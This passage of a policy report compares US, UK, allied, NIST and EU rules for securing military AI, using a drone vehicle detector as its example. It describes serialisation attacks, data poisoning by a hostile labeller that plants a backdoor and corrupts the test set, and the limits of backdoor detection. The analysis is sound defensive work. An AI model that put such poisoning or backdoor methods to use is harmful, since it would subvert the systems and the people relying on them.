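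The tables also have gaps. They list provenance only under design and integrity checks (SI-7) only under development. The table for the use phase omits SI-7, even though someone could still replace the detector while a courier carries it to the aircraft. The development table lists SI-7's cryptographic protection, the control closest to a digital signature, but marks it for the infrastructure and not for the model.

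The guide covers most of the threats in Section 1512, though often in different words:

| Threat in Section 1512 | What the guide's tables list |
|---|---|
| Serialisation attacks | Not named |
| Model tampering | Poisoned data, changed labels and altered training |
| Data leakage | Inferring training data and inverting the model |
| Prompt injection | Only "injection attacks", with no mention of prompts |
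| Model extraction | Extracting or replicating the model, or training a substitute |
| Jailbreaks | Not named |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromised hardware, data, software or models |

The Pentagon issued the guide five months before the law, so these omissions don't show that it ignored Congress. One control also fits pickle files well, because it keeps outside code from running automatically. An engineer who already knows about pickle could use this control to justify a ban on pickle files, but nobody would learn from the tables that a model file can run code.

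The guide describes its contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets the people responsible for each system choose suitable controls. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems in operation, but it advises organisations to use it in their annual reviews. If a serious flaw remains, the authorising official can approve the system by documenting the reasons and the remaining risk.

This flexibility is reasonable, since a model that sorts spare parts should not need 200 controls. But it lets a programme under pressure to deliver leave out the controls that take longest.

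One of the guide's most useful recommendations for the detector is that programmes get an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, its protection should follow the Pentagon's anti-tamper rules. A programme that skips this step might put the detector's weights on an aircraft without considering what would happen if an enemy captured the aircraft.

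### When the guide becomes a condition

The tailoring guide has more force for AI tools used to develop the Pentagon's proprietary software. Under the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, the department's organisations may use an AI tool for this work only if its makers developed it with the guide's security requirements and the Pentagon has formally authorised it. The supplier must also guarantee that it won't share government data or prompts, or use them to train outside models, and must let the Pentagon audit the tool's use.

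MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, also reads the guide as a condition for using these tools. The guide lets each organisation choose its controls, so it is unclear what the condition requires. Two makers of coding assistants could both claim to meet it with quite different measures. In practice, the authorising official will probably decide what is enough.

The condition could apply to an assistant that writes the code for rescaling the drone's camera images, but it would not apply to the vehicle detector, which doesn't write software. The instruction treats code from coding assistants as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

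Other parts of the instruction are more relevant to the detector. All software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of what it contains and how its makers built it. For outside components, staff must consider whether the publisher signs its releases and whether a foreign adversary might control the project. If the Pentagon treats a model file as software, these rules would cover much of what the contractor should record about its base model.

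Software teams must also keep a record of the AI models and important datasets they use to generate or test software. Officials compare this record to a software bill of materials, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Under a narrow reading of the rule, teams would have to record the coding assistant but not the public model from which the contractor built the detector.

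The instruction also excludes software developed with certain research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. The contractor may have chosen its base model and hired its labellers long before then. If nobody kept records at that stage, it may be impossible to trace where every picture came from.

The rule on outside services is much clearer. Staff may not put non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's own systems and the Pentagon has approved it. This rule addresses the case of the officer with the secret report more directly than any technical defence does.

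### Security and speed

While Congress was asking for more security, the administration was pressing for faster adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy set a target of making new models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It directed agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and gave them 120 days to update their buying procedures accordingly.

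Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that the memorandum shifts priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That describes its priorities fairly, but the memorandum also imposes security duties. By early October 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to develop a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices and submit standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials review both before any publication, so outsiders may see them much later or not at all.

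The memorandum also calls for partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships could involve sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and running joint red-team exercises.

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that earlier rules kept advanced technology from the troops and left the military dependent on single suppliers, while rival states kept deploying their own AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* cites agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. A military with several suppliers can switch to another if one fails or withdraws.

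Slow approval also creates a security risk, because the drone unit flies with its old detector for longer, even if an enemy has already designed paint to fool it.

The case for caution is that some checks take time, and people tend to skip them under a deadline. How much a 30-day target matters depends on the threat. It leaves plenty of time to convert a pickle file, check a signature and wait for news of a crude software attack like the one on LiteLLM, but much less to search for backdoors. But nobody has a reliable test for backdoors in the largest language models, so a six-month delay might add little more than the chance that someone else finds one.

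The target therefore seems easier to justify for a chatbot that drafts routine documents than for the vehicle detector. The detector needs tests on its final 8-bit version, test attacks by people with full access to its weights, and outdoor trials. A new base model doesn't make any of this work faster.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of its CMMC programme and began a review meant to reduce the burden on companies while preserving cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Phase II, which was due to start on 10 November, would have required many contractors to have outside assessors certify their security instead of assessing it themselves.

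Small companies reasonably complain about the cost of certification. If a ten-person firm with a good labelling tool leaves the defence market because it can't afford to be certified, the Pentagon loses a supplier and depends more on the rest. But a company that grades its own security has a reason to grade generously, and state hackers have already stolen a drone vision kit from a company of this kind. The suspension alone does not cancel the security rules that the assessors would have checked.

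The suspension and review of CMMC's next phase complicate Section 1513, which directs the Pentagon to build its AI framework on existing programmes, including CMMC, as far as possible.

Congress and the Pentagon may disagree less about security than about other aspects of AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes cybersecurity as a safety-related area where the two appear to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes capabilities "employed securely". This agreement will have little effect on the drone unit until it is written into a contract or an authorisation.

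### Excluding a supplier

In Pentagon procurement, "supply-chain risk" is a legal designation as well as an everyday term for any danger that comes through a supplier. A law that predates the 2026 act defines it as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or stop it working properly. The definition covers design, manufacture, delivery and maintenance, so it would apply to a backdoored base model or a tampered update.

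If the Pentagon finds such a risk in a national security system, it can exclude the supplier from the contract or stop a contractor from using that supplier as a subcontractor. Officials must first conclude that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. In some cases they can withhold their reasons, and the supplier then can't challenge the decision through an ordinary bid protest.

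The designation drew wide attention in 2026, when the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic. The dispute raises the question of whether the label suits an American company that isn't accused of working for an enemy. A supplier that openly limits how customers may use its model can create a serious problem for a military that depends on that model. But the statutory definition fits sabotage much better than open limits, because the military can read those limits before it signs, whereas sabotage works because the victim doesn't know about it.

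NSPM-11 addresses dependence on suppliers more directly. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The detector largely meets this requirement because the unit runs its own copy on a disconnected network. A commercial chatbot on the company's servers does not, unless the contract prevents the company from replacing the model or cutting off access.

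The same clause is useful against tampering. A contractor that changed the detector in a routine update without disclosing it would break the rule even if it meant well, so the unit has good reason to insist on a signed file and a list of changes with every update.

The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes work those companies do as subcontractors. The memorandum does not name any companies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) lists this requirement among the main points for suppliers. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

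A good argument for this power is that troops need to know their tools will work in a war. But the policies are broad, and a company may not know in advance which conduct would count against it. A sudden termination could also harm the drone unit. If the contractor's labelling tool used a language model from the excluded company, the contractor would have to find every use of that model and test a replacement. A complete bill of materials would make the search much quicker.

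### Bans on foreign models

Congress itself decided whether the Pentagon may use some foreign models. The Congressional Research Service summarises Section 1532 as barring the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, and systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

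The Secretary can waive the Pentagon ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for activities such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. This matters for security because analysts need to run a Chinese model to look for backdoors in it or to learn how an enemy's detector might behave.

In the same act, Congress banned these models and ordered an assessment of the risk from foreign models, so it imposed the ban before the assessment was done. But a ban based on origin is simpler to apply than a test for hidden behaviour, because an official can look up who made a model.

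The ban works less well when people modify and rename models, because the contractor could unknowingly put a banned model's weights into the detector. Before fine-tuning starts, the contractor should require ExampleLab to state in writing which model aerial-base came from, and choose another base model if ExampleLab won't.

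## Allied guidance and technical standards

The tables in the Pentagon's tailoring guide don't name serialisation attacks, but advice published three months later by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, on 16 October 2025, does. The Centre updated the advice in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the US National Security Agency, co-sealed (endorsed) it. The New Zealand guidance mentioned earlier is the same document.

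### The eight-nation guidance

For each risk, the agencies give a question that a buyer can put to a supplier. The question for serialisation attacks is "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A contractor who accepts only safetensors files has a better answer than one who relies on a scanner, since, as the agencies warn, the effectiveness of security tools can be hard to verify.

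Against serialisation attacks, the agencies recommend formats that can't run code, graph formats that are fixed once saved, and restricted loading such as PyTorch's weights-only mode. They write that these measures rarely have significant downsides, which is fair for a new model but not for a programme with 200 old pickle files. A fixed graph also keeps any backdoor it contained when it was saved. The agencies point out that attackers can also put malicious code in an installation or preprocessing script, so the contractor has to check more than the model file.

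To counter model poisoning, the agencies recommend trusted suppliers, hashes or signatures, a register of approved versions and repeated performance tests. They add that a test is worthless if somebody has also poisoned the comparison data. Suppose the contractor sets aside 5,000 labelled pictures for testing, and 50 of them show trucks with white diamonds that a hostile labeller marked "no vehicle". A detector backdoored to miss those trucks would match the 50 labels, while an untampered detector would find the trucks and score one percentage point lower because the test would count 50 errors. The contractor would then have a reason to choose the tampered model.

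Another suggestion is a reproducible build, in which the developer releases a model's components and build instructions, and the user builds the model and compares its hash with the developer's. This works well for ordinary software but is harder for a trained model, because computers round numbers as they add them. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the 1 is added first and 1 if it is added last. Graphics cards often add numbers in a varying order, so two training runs can produce slightly different weights, and therefore completely different hashes, without any tampering. To make the hashes match, the contractor would have to fix the order of the calculations, the random starting weights and every software version.

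If it did, a second team with the right clearance could retrain the vehicle detector and show that nobody had edited the weights after the original training. This would not reveal poisoned pictures, because retraining on them would produce the same backdoor.

The agencies also recommend models that are easier to explain, including language models that write out their reasoning. This is a less convincing defence against tampering, because the vehicle detector produces no written reasoning and a language model's reasoning may leave out a trigger.

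To deal with malware hidden in the weights, the agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use. They recommend the same techniques against some poisoning attacks, but simple pruning did poorly against backdoors in the TrojAI tests.

The agencies ask how an organisation reduces "the potential damage from exposed training data", which assumes that some of it may leak. Besides the anonymisation, differential privacy and synthetic data mentioned earlier, they recommend removing data that the model doesn't need. For example, the contractor could crop each drone picture closely around the truck, so that an enemy who recovered the picture wouldn't see the depot behind it. However, the detector might lose accuracy, since it would learn less about how trucks look in their surroundings.

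For outside services, the agencies suggest contract terms that restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training and give the customer a right to audit. The measures are voluntary, and each organisation decides which to apply after assessing its own risks.

### British defence rules

The main UK directive on AI in defence is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. It covers ethics, safety and human control as well as security, and requires project teams to analyse the risks of data poisoning and misleading inputs.

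Its clearest rule for the vehicle detector is that a model developed with classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and staff must consider whether the combined data calls for a higher one. The Pentagon's guide leaves classification to existing policy.

The directive also requires staff to ensure that someone has checked and documented the provenance of all data used to train and test an AI system, including third-party data. One stated purpose is to keep out vulnerabilities introduced by an adversary. Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the person responsible for the risk must have enough information about the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

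ExampleLab's aerial-base would have trouble meeting these rules because it comes without a list of its training data. On a strict reading, a British project couldn't use it. But the ministry accepts that outside software and data are harder to check than components made to order, and asks suppliers for "compelling arguments" that the finished system still deserves confidence. A project team could read this as permission to use aerial-base with extra tests, though the directive doesn't specify how many would be enough.

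Under another rule, a team that tests a model on different equipment from the final system must analyse and deal with the differences. This gives the unit one more reason to test the 8-bit detector on the aircraft's own processor.

JSP 936 applies primarily to government rather than the private sector, according to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. It affects suppliers through contracts, because ministry teams must require evidence from them. Its rules are compulsory, but in the cover note the UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

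Version 1.1 of the directive, from November 2024, appears to be the current edition. The ministry undertook to review it at least every two years, so a review is due around November 2026. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a letter from June 2026, defence leaders promised a new strategic approach and a legal and ethical framework for AI. They also plan to explore, with the UK's AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Doing so for hidden backdoors would be very ambitious, given TrojAI's uneven results.

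British defence procurement is also speeding up. Since April 2026, software and AI have had a three-month fast track, compared with an earlier average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. A contractor with good records can probably show where its images came from within three months, but one that never recorded who labelled them may never be able to.

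### The NCSC principles and NATO

The NCSC developed its 2022 machine-learning principles by imagining attacks on a generic project, from initial design to the model's retirement. The principles are non-binding and are meant to aid judgement, not to serve as a checklist. A British defence team can therefore choose not to follow one, but it has to follow any JSP 936 requirement worded with "must".

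The principles are more useful than JSP 936 on some technical points. The NCSC advises owners to limit access to a model, log the queries it receives and weigh the value of detailed outputs against the help they give an attacker. It also recommends using a model no larger than the task requires and disposing of it carefully when it is retired. Disposal is easy to overlook. When the drone unit replaces its detector, old copies may remain on memory cards and training machines, and an enemy who obtained one could study it for weaknesses that the new version shares.

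The NCSC also warns that a model can't be trusted to report its own failure, and suggests putting fixed rules around it. For example, if radar shows a truck-sized object moving along a road and the detector finds nothing, a rule could send the picture to an analyst. The rule would help against both painted camouflage and a planted backdoor because it doesn't depend on why the detector failed.

In 2021 NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. Under the reliability principle, members are to test a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The principles are general and don't specify which file formats a contractor should accept or how to check a model's weights.

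A NATO certificate might eventually be more specific. In its 2024 directive, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If the standard covers security in detail, one ally could rely on another's tests instead of repeating them all. For now, a British organisation that wants to use a foreign model, even one from a close ally, must satisfy itself that the model meets British policy.

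### Names for attacks and lists of controls

Security staff in different countries can't easily share warnings if they use different names for the same attack, such as "model poisoning" and "tampering". NIST's taxonomy gives each attack a definition and a code. It groups attacks partly by the attacker's goal, so one method can have several codes. The eight-nation guidance matches model poisoning to three: NISTAML.011 for attacks on availability, NISTAML.026 for attacks on integrity, and NISTAML.051 for attacks through the supply chain. The taxonomy covers serialisation attacks and hidden malware less precisely, and the agencies match both only to part of NISTAML.05, the general group for supply-chain attacks.

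MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists attackers' tactics, which are aims such as gathering information about a target, and the techniques they use for each. MITRE's report *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) explains that ATLAS draws on real-world attacks and on demonstrations by researchers and red teams. An entry therefore shows that an attack is possible, but not necessarily that a criminal or a hostile state has used it.

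Neither catalogue sets out what the drone unit should do. American agencies use NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, for that purpose. Kressel and colleagues link its controls to the threats in ATLAS. They divide an AI system into its environment, software platform, model and data, because the same control can mean different things in each. For example, access control covers who can log in to the training server at the environment level and who can change a label at the data level.

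They also take almost the same view of secrecy as the British directive. They argue that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive. They base this on the Bell-LaPadula model, an old rule of computer security under which information must not flow from a more secret system to a less secret one. A contractor that fine-tuned a detector on classified pictures and then reused the weights in a civilian product would break this rule, even if it never copied a picture. But their report is not official government policy.

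NIST is preparing its own selections from SP 800-53, called overlays. An overlay lists the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to adapt them. In a January outline, NIST (2026) describes the method:

1. Match each attack in the taxonomy to controls that could prevent or limit it.
2. Mark the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it follows NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
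3. Adapt the controls to a particular use.

The overlay most relevant to the vehicle detector covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI. Its outline gives 11 controls as examples and proposes 48 more, including provenance, integrity checks, differential privacy and measures against unauthorised removal of data. Each finished entry should list the attacks it addresses, which the Pentagon's much longer tables don't do.

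The overlay would still fit the detector imperfectly. Its two worked cases are predicting when machinery will need repair and screening job applicants, and neither involves an enemy who chooses what the camera records. The assumption of moderate impact is also doubtful for a detector whose mistakes could lead to deaths.

The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document listed on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The main change that month was to the name, because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.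 Organisations will be able to choose how many of the suggestions to adopt.

### The European Union's military exclusion

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. However, Article 2 excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company supplies or uses them. The Act therefore places no cybersecurity duties on the maker of the vehicle detector. National security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, so a European army needs rules from its own government.

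The exclusion depends on what a system is used for. If the contractor sold the same detector to a police force, the Act would cover that use, and Article 15 would apply if the use counted as high-risk. A company that offers one system to both armies and civilian customers can't use the exclusion to avoid its civilian duties. An army that buys such a system may therefore benefit from protections that the Act does not require for military use.

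### Recommended measures and their legal force

| Threat | Measure recommended | Document | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serialisation attacks | Formats that can't run code, or weights-only loading | Eight-nation guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre) | No |
| Tampering | Analysis of poisoning risks; hashes or signatures on model files | JSP 936 (UK Ministry of Defence) for the analysis; eight-nation guidance for hashes and signatures | The analysis binds British defence staff; the rest binds nobody |
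| Training-data leakage | Classifying the model at least as highly as its data; differential privacy where possible | JSP 936 for classification; eight-nation guidance for differential privacy | Classification binds British defence staff; differential privacy binds nobody |
| Model copying | Limited access, logged queries and less detailed answers | Machine-learning principles (NCSC) | No |
| Supply-chain compromise | Documented origins for all data; an AI bill of materials | JSP 936 for data; eight-nation guidance for the bill of materials | Data records bind British defence staff, and suppliers if their contracts say so; the bill of materials binds nobody |

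The eight agencies, the British ministry and NIST agree most on the need for organisations to know where their data and models came from. Provenance records are therefore a safe investment for a contractor that sells to several allies, since one good set could serve them all. The same bodies also expect testing to continue after a system enters service.

The compulsory British measures mostly concern analysis and records. The most specific technical advice, to stop using file formats that can run code, is voluntary, although it is easy to apply to new models and easy to check. A buyer can make it binding by adding one sentence to a contract.

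There is much less advice on model copying. The eight-nation guidance mentions extraction only as something that security tools can test for. The NCSC's suggestions suit an online service, where the owner can count queries and close accounts, but they don't help once an enemy has the aircraft. The eight agencies don't discuss captured equipment, so the drone unit has to rely on military anti-tamper rules for that.
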